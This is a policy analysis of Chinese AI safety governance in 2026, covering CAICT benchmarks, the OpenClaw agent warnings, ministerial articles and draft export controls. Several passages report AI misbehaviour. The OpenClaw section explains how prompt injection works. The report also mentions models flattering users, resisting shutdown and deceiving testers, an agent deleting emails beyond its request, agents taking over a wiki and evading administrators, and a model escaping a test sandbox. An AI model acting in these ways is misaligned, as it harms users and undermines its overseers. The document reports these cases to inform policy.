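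In November CAICT published a test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users when it should hold to the facts or its principles. 钛媒体's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) gives the results for 26 models, which the announcement did not name. On average they gave in to the user 9.4 per cent of the time, and the worst did so 25.5 per cent of the time. Fourteen models were above 10 per cent, 11 were below 5 per cent and only one was in between. The average therefore describes almost none of the models, and the choice of model makes a large difference to a user who wants honest advice.

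### How CAICT ranks risks

CAICT's safety research report of 24 November 2025 sets out which dangers it thinks deserve attention first. It ranks them by the severity of the harm, the likelihood that it will occur and the maturity of the technology involved. Concordia AI describes four levels of priority:

| Priority | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious and likely, and already present in current systems | None given |
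| Medium | Less serious, but likely and based on mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Extremely serious, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| Low | Limited in reach or still experimental | Uses of AI that are still at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT gives medium to low priority to the risk of losing control of AGI (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) because it expects neither the technology nor the danger soon. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report also has a category of "frontier risks" that includes models resisting alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend.

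The ranking is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget among everyday problems, but it suits extreme risks less well. An immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon, so CAICT in effect lowers the priority of loss of control twice for the same reason. Preparation may also take years, so researchers who wait until a danger is likely before giving it priority may not have working safeguards in time.

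The case for the low ranking has since weakened. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 listed resistance to shutdown and deception of testers among the faults of existing models. CAICT's own criteria give high priority to serious and likely risks that already appear in current systems. CAICT could still argue that these faults fall far short of a general AI that nobody can stop, but they include some of the behaviour that could lead to one.

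The report also leaves out biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Concordia AI finds this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. The first round of safety testing included questions about dangerous chemicals, so CAICT has at least some experience in this area.

### The commitments of 17 companies

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed AI Safety Commitments that AIIA had launched. The signatories included the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls the document the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken.

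The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams and test their models rigorously, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, allow outside oversight and support research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots. These commitments are not legally binding.

Three Chinese companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those commitments place more emphasis on defining thresholds for unacceptable risk. Without a threshold, a company can test a model as promised, find that it is dangerous and still release it.

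CAICT then asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments. It asked about their safety teams and evaluation datasets so that it could compile good practice for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as references. The request was for reports to CAICT, not public disclosure.

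Seven months after Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu signed, CAICT rated 11 of their 15 models in its coding tests a medium or high risk. These results show that a signature was a poor guide to the safety of a company's models. They do not prove that the companies broke their promises, since they may have developed some of the models before signing.

### A second benchmark and an industry standard

In July 2026 another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for large models. According to Chen, the centre said that current frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance. It plans to assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will send models large numbers of unusual inputs to look for failures, and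 people will oversee the process.

The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the testing standard for chatbot registration. The centre also wants to support industrial compliance. It is therefore probably building a tool to help companies prepare for the rules of the cyberspace regulator (CAC), more than a new test of dangerous capabilities. If so, MIIT would be providing technical services for an approval procedure that CAC controls.

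In July, MIIT also approved YD/T 7173-2026, an industry standard on AI risk management that CAICT had drafted with 22 universities, institutes and companies. The standard took effect on 1 November 2026 but is only recommended. Song Jie (2026) explains in *推动AI强化安全治理能力*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, that developers and users of AI systems who follow it must sort the risks they find into four grades. Minor financial loss or damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk, while a halt to its essential business or a leak of critical data is severe.

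The standard also calls for independent audits of how a system operates and what it produces. CAICT plans to try the standard in finance and medicine. If banks and hospitals start to demand such audits, their suppliers will have a stronger reason to let outsiders test their systems, and CAICT will have more customers.

### What voluntary tests can show

CAICT asks many models the same questions, so it can find weaknesses that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publish. It can also change its tests quickly. It moved from testing for offensive answers to testing for attack code within about a year, whereas the 2025 registration standard kept the 2024 list of risks.

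CAICT can also report failures more candidly because its tests have no legal consequences. CAC has to decide whether the public may use a chatbot, so its test needs a pass mark that responsible companies can meet. CAICT can set a task that most models fail and report the result as a problem for the whole industry, as it did with the coding models. But a bad result does not oblige anyone to act, and CAICT cannot order repairs to a model it calls high-risk or stop people from downloading it.

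Results from voluntary rounds may make the industry look safer than it is, because a company that expects a poor score can decline to take part. This is less of a problem for open-source models, which CAICT can download and test without the developer's consent. It cannot do this with closed models or models that a company uses only internally.

MIIT also has a conflict of interest, as it does in ethics review, because its job includes promoting the AI industry and companies use CAICT's certificates to sell their products. Outsiders cannot easily check anonymous scores, and CAICT has little incentive to embarrass a leading Chinese company by naming it. The results could still be accurate, and the coding figures are unflattering to the industry.

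The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took the opposite approach in July 2026, when it assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of a named Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Customers can act on a report like that. However, an American agency risks little by criticising a Chinese competitor, so a fairer comparison would be with how CAISI treats American companies.

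CAICT recognises that the methods are immature. In the preface to its separate governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), it writes that AI safety is harder to test than traditional network or data security and that defences are still at an exploratory stage.

### CAICT as a partner for foreign institutes

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* names CAICT as one of the five most promising Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes and recommends that they cooperate on evaluations. The main reason is that CAICT already does comparable work in technical research, standards and international cooperation. CAICT also leads AIIA, which gives it influence over companies that a foreign institute could not easily reach. In a 2023 paper, it also showed interest in the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control, and called for countries to explore testing methods together.

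This recommendation dates from October 2024. Since then, CAICT has become a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association and has published much more about its tests. It also takes part in international safety work. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Liu Bo of CAICT as a contributor, alongside researchers from Britain, the United States and India.

The same 2023 paper called for cooperation that respects each country's "political security". CAICT's benchmark tests for politically sensitive content, and the study warns that Chinese state-linked institutions may define terms such as "public order and morality" differently from their counterparts in democracies. A foreign institute could hardly endorse a combined safety score that rewards a model for avoiding criticism of the Chinese government.

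Misuse of coding models is a better place to start. Malware does the same damage in any country, CAICT has a tested method, and both sides could run it on open-source models without giving each other access to confidential systems. The two sides would still have to agree on how much to share, because details of which prompts defeat a model's safeguards would also help attackers. Weapons and loss of control would be harder subjects, since CAICT left weapons out of its 2025 report and gave loss of control a low priority.

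## Security agencies and the 2026 warnings about the OpenClaw agent

Five Chinese state bodies issued six public warnings about the AI agent OpenClaw between 5 February and 17 March 2026. The industry ministry (MIIT) issued the first, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the intelligence service, issued the last. The testing institute CAICT began assessing add-on "skills" for AI agents in April, more than two months after the first warning.

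OpenClaw is free, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and a messaging app, and can then tell it to sort files, answer email or make payments. Its logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users call running it "raising a lobster". On 6 March nearly 1,000 people queued at Tencent's headquarters for help installing it, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026).

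Chatbot registration does not reach someone who downloads OpenClaw and runs it at home, which probably explains why the agencies turned to warnings.

### Six warnings in six weeks

| Date (2026) | Body | Dangers named | Audience | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT's vulnerability platform | Weak default settings that invite attacks and leaks | Organisations running OpenClaw | Check what is open to the internet; tighten logins and access |
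| 3 March | Account linked to the state secrets administration | Leaks of information | Government agencies | Extreme caution |
| 10 March | CNCERT, the emergency response team | Hidden instructions in web pages, misread intentions, malicious plug-ins, known software flaws | Institutions and individuals | Control network access, check plug-ins, install patches |
| 11 March | MIIT's vulnerability platform | Separate risks for offices, software work, personal use and trading | Party and government bodies, companies, individuals | "Six dos and six don'ts" |
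| 13 March | Information centre of the Ministry of Public Security | Open remote access, unencrypted keys, agents that ignore instructions | Organisations and individuals | Stay on local networks; let the agent run only approved commands |
| 17 March | MSS | Device takeover, data theft, malicious plug-ins, misinformation, fraud | The general public | Minimum permissions, encryption, activity logs, isolation |

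Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* points out that MIIT's February alert was not a ban. The public warnings that followed were not bans either.

In its alert, CNCERT explained why OpenClaw is risky even when nobody has tampered with it. The agent needs extensive privileges to work, including access to local files and permission to install extensions. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that CNCERT said the default security settings are "extremely fragile", so an attacker who finds a way in can easily take over the system.

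One way to attack OpenClaw is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to summarise a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's access keys to a certain address. The language model receives both the request and the page as text, and may treat the attacker's instruction as part of its task. OpenClaw would then send the keys.

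OpenClaw can do damage without any attacker if it misreads what a user wants. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked it to review emails for deletion, and it began deleting them. She had to shut down her computer to stop it, Asia Times reports. The security firm Snyk also found critical security problems in 13 per cent of the plug-ins, called skills, on two popular download sites, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026).

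A day after CNCERT, MIIT published the most practical of the warnings, which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) dates to Wednesday 11 March. Its advice covers four settings. In an office, a bad plug-in could let an attacker move through the internal network. In financial trading, an agent without a circuit breaker could go out of control and keep placing orders, so MIIT wanted people to confirm key operations. MIIT also told users not to use any skill that prompts them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password, a rule that non-experts can follow.

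Zhao (2026) reports in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* that the police ministry's centre counted more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet, about 23,000 of them in China.

The MSS published its guidance, titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a week after CNCERT's alert. Much of its advice was similar to the earlier warnings. The ministry told users to give the agent as few permissions as possible, run it in an isolated environment and treat it as a "digital employee". It also added a warning about harm to people other than the agent's owner. A hijacked agent could spread misinformation or help commit fraud, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026).

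The manual's friendly title helped it spread. The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

### What users, companies and officials did

By 11 March, some people who had paid 500 yuan to have OpenClaw installed were paying 199 yuan to have it removed, according to the headline of a newspaper article published that day, *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026). The article also said that the version installed on a user's own computer was the safe one because the data stayed there. CNCERT had warned the day before that attackers could take over a computer running the agent.

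The warnings were only one reason for the retreat. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) describes non-technical users who found an agent too difficult, slow and expensive to set up. Others lost data. A Shanghai consultant told The Wire China that QClaw, Tencent's tool for running OpenClaw through WeChat, permanently erased dozens of documents when he asked it to sort files into two folders. His experience is a reason to doubt the hope an industry analyst expressed to Global Times that homegrown alternatives would reduce the risks, since a Chinese version may keep data in China but can misread an instruction just as badly.

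Technology companies continued to back the agent after the warnings. On 18 March, the day after the MSS published its manual, Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, told investors that the rise of "lobsters" suited the company's strengths. Local governments had also committed to supporting the technology. Shenzhen's Longgang district had proposed awards of up to 2 million yuan for developers, and *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026), published on 24 March, still listed Shenzhen and Hefei among the cities with supportive policies.

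The central government wants more than 70 per cent of enterprises in sectors such as health care and manufacturing to use agents by 2027, so this is not simply a case of local enthusiasm against central caution. Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* argues that the craze conflicted with the Party's instinct for control. That is true of government offices but less so of the wider economy, where officials mostly told people how to use the software more safely.

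The response inside the state was much stricter. Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. Some employees had to report existing installations so that they could be checked and possibly removed. Some could not use OpenClaw even on personal phones connected to the office network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval. Bloomberg's evidence therefore does not support later accounts of a general ban on state employees using OpenClaw.

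These notices probably changed more behaviour than any public warning did, because bank employees can be disciplined for ignoring a superior's instruction, while a private user who ignores CNCERT risks only the consequences of an attack.

### A software flaw or a threat to the state

Suppose an official in a provincial transport office uses OpenClaw to sort work email, and a hidden instruction makes it forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. CNCERT would want to know how the instruction got through and which setting or patch would stop the next one. The state secrets administration would ask what was in the mailbox. The MSS would mainly want to know who received it, because a foreign intelligence service could have planted the instruction.

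Each agency focuses on the part of the event it can act on, which is espionage for the MSS and flaws in OpenClaw's code for CNCERT. Because Xi Jinping treats data as a core part of national security, a leak that a foreign regulator might handle as a privacy breach can become a national security matter in China if it involves enough data or a sensitive government office.

Misinformation is on the MSS list for a similar reason. The ministry is responsible for political security as well as counter-intelligence, so it has to worry that thousands of hijacked accounts could post false information.

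Even so, the March manual was fairly restrained. In *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, Purbrick (2025) argues that the ministry's online campaigns try to instil suspicion of foreigners, especially Westerners. The passages of the manual that Asia Times quotes read more like routine corporate IT instructions. The foreign threat became much more prominent in September, when the minister himself wrote about AI.

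### Chen Yixin's two articles

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had discussed AI in a long essay on national security, published in April 2025 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. AI took up only part of one paragraph, but it was the only technology Chen named. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Chen wrote that AI was developing explosively, that advanced countries were maliciously trying to stop others from catching up, and that China needed better risk assessment to keep technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". The newsletter takes the quoted phrase as a sign of concern about loss of control. It may be right, but the phrase is a stock slogan and weak evidence of what the ministry fears.

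The second article, which Caixin reported on 13 September 2026, is entirely about AI and much more specific. Chen lists six risks:

- Political security: "hostile forces" use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and stir up conflict.
- Cyberattack: models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber speed up the search for vulnerabilities and the writing of malware, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
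- Espionage and leaks: foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign products.
- Technological monopoly: certain countries use entity lists, export controls and closed ecosystems to hold others back.
- Social governance: opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear liability outpace existing law.
- Military affairs: AI changes how armies find and strike targets, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

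Chen's article places OpenClaw under espionage and leaks, alongside the work of foreign spies. Chen mentions the remote takeover of devices and the exposure of user data, which CNCERT and MIIT had described in March as problems of settings, permissions and patches.

Four of the six risks involve foreign states or companies. None is loss of control in the sense that the standards committee TC260 used in its framework a day later. Chen's emphasis also differs from that of the cyberspace regulator, CAC. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that the CAC official Wang Lihong presented five AI security risks on 1 September, including opaque algorithms and the hijacking of agents like OpenClaw. Chen treats opaque algorithms mainly as a problem for public order.

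Chen's remedies are less distinctive. China Daily reports that Chen wants closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. Chen also calls for research on chips and basic software and for faster legislation on AI research, development and use. A platform that detected attacks by hijacked agents would be useful whoever was behind them. Domestic chips would reduce dependence on American suppliers but would not protect against malicious plug-ins.

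The MSS moved closer to the usual concerns of AI safety researchers in a WeChat article on 17 September, which described how OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki in May and June while carrying out test tasks. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages, shared ways to cheat and avoid restrictions, and set up backup pages when administrators began deleting their work, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). The ministry warned that agents become more dangerous when they can teach one another. It advised users to stop an agent at once if it exceeds its authority and to keep the records.

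The MSS also criticised the delay in telling the public. This criticism could serve to discredit an American company, but slow disclosure does leave other websites unprepared, and the ministry says similar activity later appeared on another platform. The MSS could want to discredit the company and also be concerned about security. A better test of that concern would be whether it publishes an equally detailed account of an incident involving a Chinese company's agents.

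### How much a minister's article counts

Chen's article is not a regulation, so companies do not have to connect to the supervision platform it proposes, and a court could not enforce its call for stronger security reviews. The article gives no design or legal basis for the platform.

The article still carries more weight than an expert's opinion. Chen heads both the ministry and its Party committee, so other departments can treat the article as the MSS's position when they draft rules. The article appeared in a magazine that CAC publishes, and Chen tied it to the national security section of the new five-year plan. Both details suggest he was trying to influence policy outside the ministry.

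The MSS may need that influence because, unlike the police ministry, it did not sign the main AI rules of 2021, 2022 or 2023. If it signs a future rule on agents or security reviews, the September article will look like the start of its claim to a larger role. Its support for legislation is weaker evidence of influence, since the planning agency had already promised in July to speed up an AI law.

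### Consistent advice, separate campaigns

In February and March, the five bodies broadly agreed that users should limit the agent's access, and several also told users to isolate it, check plug-ins and install security updates. Any competent security team would recommend these precautions, so the agreement does not show that the bodies coordinated their messages.

The details suggest that the agencies wrote their warnings separately. CGTN (2026) reports that CNCERT's advice on plug-ins told users to disable automatic updates, but also to install security patches promptly. The next day MIIT told them to switch on automatic update reminders. An engineer can follow both by reading each notice before installing anything, but a retiree new to the agent might not. For software work, MIIT recommended a blacklist of dangerous commands. Two days later the police ministry's centre recommended a list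 of permitted commands, which is considerably safer because it blocks every command not on the list, while a blacklist allows them.

The timing also suggests that the agencies were responding to the same craze, each through its own channel. MIIT warned about the software almost five weeks before CNCERT, and four of the six warnings then came within eight days, after the queues and the publicity. Separate channels let the MSS reach people who would never read a vulnerability bulletin, and let MIIT give companies detail that a popular manual could not. But users had to work out for themselves which list to follow.

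Coordination improved once the agencies turned from warnings to guidance. On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China jointly published recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). TC260 drafted a guide to using OpenClaw, from installation to removal. TC260's working group WG9, announced on 20 March, has vice-chairs from CNCERT, CAICT and a research institute of the police ministry, so people from three of the bodies that issued warnings, or from their subordinates, now work on the same standards.

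Standards can determine whether an agent should have a list of permitted or forbidden commands, but not whether Longgang should pay developers to build on software that a state bank forbids its staff to install. The bodies responsible for industrial policy make that decision, and they include MIIT, which issued the first warning.

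## Open-weight models and export control: the commerce ministry's role

Many of China's strongest AI models are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter them. In 2026 Chinese officials debated whether to limit such releases. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which handles export controls, led the talks. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, but the proposal would leave companies almost as free as before to publish their models.

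### Why Chinese companies publish their models

By releasing open-weight models, Chinese companies have won users they could hardly have reached otherwise. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, has explained that American customers don't accept a Chinese company's API, which gives access to a model on the company's own servers. Downloading the model lets them use it without sending their data to China.

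Open release also helps companies that are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of the computing power of the United States. A company that publishes its weights can leave much of the work of running the model to its users and keep more of its own chips for training. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can adapt their products to a published model. They need the help because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

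The state also has a security interest in open-weight models. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on confidential data, and no supplier can cut off its access.

Chinese companies differ in how much they publish. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks business reasons best explain the closed release, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. A Chinese company's decision to close a model is therefore weak evidence of government pressure.

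### Closed meetings and a proposal for three tiers

The talks on limiting foreign access began in June, according to *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a July summary by the technology newsletter Gradient Flow. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) led the talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and the state planning agency (NDRC) was also involved. The talks covered both open and closed models, and officials had made no decision by the time of the summary.

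Reuters reported in July that the proposals extended to models not yet released, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that MOFCOM was consulting semiconductor companies as well. Cheung and Wang, citing Reuters, report that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

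These details all come from press accounts of closed meetings. MOFCOM later confirmed that it had consulted major companies, research institutes and industry bodies before publishing its draft, but did not name them. NDRC's part in the talks and the National Security Law idea are therefore less certain than the consultation.

Scholars had already publicly debated limits on open-weight models. At a roundtable in May, convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Companies could release basic models after filing them with a regulator. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed, with at most a limited release under strict control. The court's role as host does not make Chen's proposal court policy.

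Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. This is much closer to a safety rule than to a test of whether a technology is "strategic".

In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness", but called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster, a researcher at Stanford, concludes that the leadership had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. He notes that the phrase about openness dates from China's 2017 AI plan, so it was not a new promise to companies that publish their weights.

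The release of Kimi K3 is better evidence of policy at the time, because the government could have stopped it. Moonshot published the weights of the model, one of the most capable Chinese models, on 27 July, ten days after the speech. MOFCOM's talks had been under way for weeks by then. That same day, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the logic of tiers to a general audience.

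### What the October draft covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under restrictions, and the restricted section is much longer. CSET, which translated the July 2025 edition, counts the catalogue among the country's three main export control lists. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has revised it with the science ministry (MOST) since 2001. The AI proposal would be another revision, so it needs neither a new AI law nor approval from the internet regulator (CAC).

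MOFCOM and MOST's Announcement No. 48 (2026) proposes adding 40 technologies to the export-control catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November, and the announcement gives no date for the final catalogue.

The technical limits are in an annex. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, sets out the main ones, and MOFCOM's spokesperson described the two cyber entries:

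- **Prohibited:** technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI; large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law; high-performance agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.
- **Restricted:** AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities; large models trained on "important data", the next category down; the core technology of any model that involves at least 10^26 floating-point operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable.

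The draft restricts agents that reach any of several performance thresholds. One applies to systems that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once and also meet targets for speed and consistency. Another covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90 per cent of the time. The draft also restricts some chip designs and technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips.

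Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The draft would exempt technology that is already in the public domain, which includes the published versions of Kimi and Qwen but not ERNIE, a closed model.

Suppose a bank in Malaysia wants to use ERNIE. According to the answers MOFCOM's spokesperson gave on the day of the announcement, the requirements Baidu would have to meet depend on how the bank gets access.

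| How the bank gets access | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API | Outside the controls |
| From a copy on Baidu's own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence may be available |
| From a copy on the bank's own servers | Covered; Baidu needs a licence |
| By downloading weights that Baidu has published | Baidu gets an automatic licence to publish; the public-domain exemption then applies |

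The spokesperson said that automatic licensing would let companies export almost as soon as they report. The same treatment would cover work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with technology exports for training and shared projects. China proposed the organization, and 29 countries joined as founding members in July.

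One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with MOFCOM before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of its owner. They must state the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. Companies decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The requirement also covers exports already under way. The announcement gives no grounds on which MOFCOM could refuse a registration.

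Six days later Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The speed suggests that registration was not a great obstacle for these two companies. But state media had an obvious interest in publicising successes, and the announcement does not show how MOFCOM treats a company it distrusts.

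The top-ten rule could be hard to apply because Rong does not explain whose ranking counts. In October, Rong placed DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the global top ten, but in the December ranking by CAICT, the industry ministry's testing institute, MiniMax's M4 was the only Chinese model in the top ten. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so if it were closed, whether it needed a licence could depend on which ranking MOFCOM used and from which month.

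### Misuse, leakage or bargaining

MOFCOM presents the AI controls as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Its main example is malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure or get past national defences, especially in the hands of "non-state actors". AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had worried Beijing by showing how AI could speed up cyberattacks. The draft's two cyber entries address this danger.

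Officials had reasons to worry about Chinese models too. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. But Webster cites a US–UK government analysis that found the leading Chinese models well behind their American rivals in offensive cyber capability. Webster suggests that officials may still feel they have time, because American companies are likely to encounter new dangers first. That assumption is risky because Kimi K3 had already got around a British test sandbox in August.

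The blocked sale of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, is the clearest further evidence that Beijing wanted to keep technology in Chinese hands. The company behind Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced that December that it would buy Manus for a reported US$2 billion to US$2.5 billion. NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it would not go ahead. MOFCOM's registration rule now covers changes of control as well as the sale of patents and licences, so officials would learn of a similar deal earlier.

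MOFCOM has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. This makes more sense for protecting a commercial lead than for preventing misuse, because an outdated hacking tool can still damage a hospital that runs old software. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the purpose was to prevent an "outflow of core technologies".

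The case for reading the draft as a bargaining move rests mostly on timing and precedent. In August 2020 China added speech recognition and personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue while the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, as the Taipei Times (2020) reported. The change gave Beijing a possible say in the sale. In October 2025 MOFCOM announced a set of export controls, and a month later it suspended them until 10 November 2026, pending negotiations with Washington, according to the US law firm Pillsbury. MOFCOM has therefore used controls in negotiations before, and the new draft appeared less than four weeks before the suspension was due to end.

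US actions had given Beijing reasons to want leverage. In June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). On 20 October MOFCOM condemned a US order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and urged Washington to revoke it and make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*). The journalist Rong interprets the export list as a bargaining chip in talks on AI governance, but MOFCOM insists that the revision does not target any country.

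Bargaining with the United States may have influenced the timing of the rules, but it explains little of their detail. A threat would not require a limit on the number of tools an agent can use. The rules on licensing, ownership and sensitive data fit best with the aim of preventing leakage.

### Which bodies favour openness

In the documents, neither MOFCOM nor NDRC is simply for or against open models. MOFCOM led the talks on restrictions, then proposed automatic licences for open release. NDRC took part in those talks and blocked the sale of Manus, but it also promotes AI cooperation with developing countries, which relies on their access to Chinese models. NDRC appears to want foreigners to use Chinese AI without owning the companies that make it.

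MOST's signature on the announcement shows that it accepted the draft, but not whether it wanted stricter or looser terms. In its risk framework, the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends open source as a remedy for dependence on foreign suppliers but also warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards. CAC, which guides TC260's work, did not sign the October announcement.

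### Whether the rule measures danger

If the draft is safety policy, it should be strictest on the models that could do the most harm. The entries on malicious code and software vulnerabilities fit that aim because they are based on what the technology does. The limits on computation and parameters are rougher measures of potential harm, but larger models are generally more capable and may be more dangerous.

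The draft's data rules depend on where a model's training data came from, regardless of what the model can do. They would prohibit a Chinese company from exporting a model trained on core data from the national power grid, even if it could only forecast electricity demand. A smaller general-purpose model trained on public web pages could be far more useful to a criminal, yet might fall below every general limit. MOFCOM's spokesperson did not say whether such a model would count as "vulnerability-finding technology" if it were good at hacking.

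The ban on exporting the grid model may still protect Chinese secrets, since a hostile state could extract useful information about the grid from the model. But the ban would do little for people elsewhere whom a dangerous AI model might harm.

MOFCOM's treatment of open weights is the strongest evidence against its safety argument. Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install ERNIE on the Malaysian bank's servers, even though it would know the customer and could set conditions in a contract. But it would get an automatic licence to publish the same model worldwide, and nobody could recall it afterwards. If misuse were the main concern, MOFCOM would have made publication harder than a sale to one bank. The exemption for APIs is easier to defend on safety grounds, because a company can watch for misuse and cut off a user.

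Cheung and Wang quote an engineer at Zhipu who sees little danger in publishing model weights, because few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. That may be true of individuals, but a criminal group can rent computers, and it does not need to threaten a country to cause serious harm.

The draft could still become a basis for safety policy. Under automatic licensing, MOFCOM would learn that a company planned to publish a model above the limits before the weights were released. If officials later decided that some models were too dangerous to publish, they could withdraw the automatic licence and require a security assessment, as Chen proposed for frontier models. MOFCOM would then need help from bodies that test models, such as CAICT, because exporters now submit details of the buyer and the deal but not safety results.

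## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has eight member organisations, including CAICT, the industry ministry's testing institute. It represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Some of its members test models, but the association does not, and it has no authority over AI companies.

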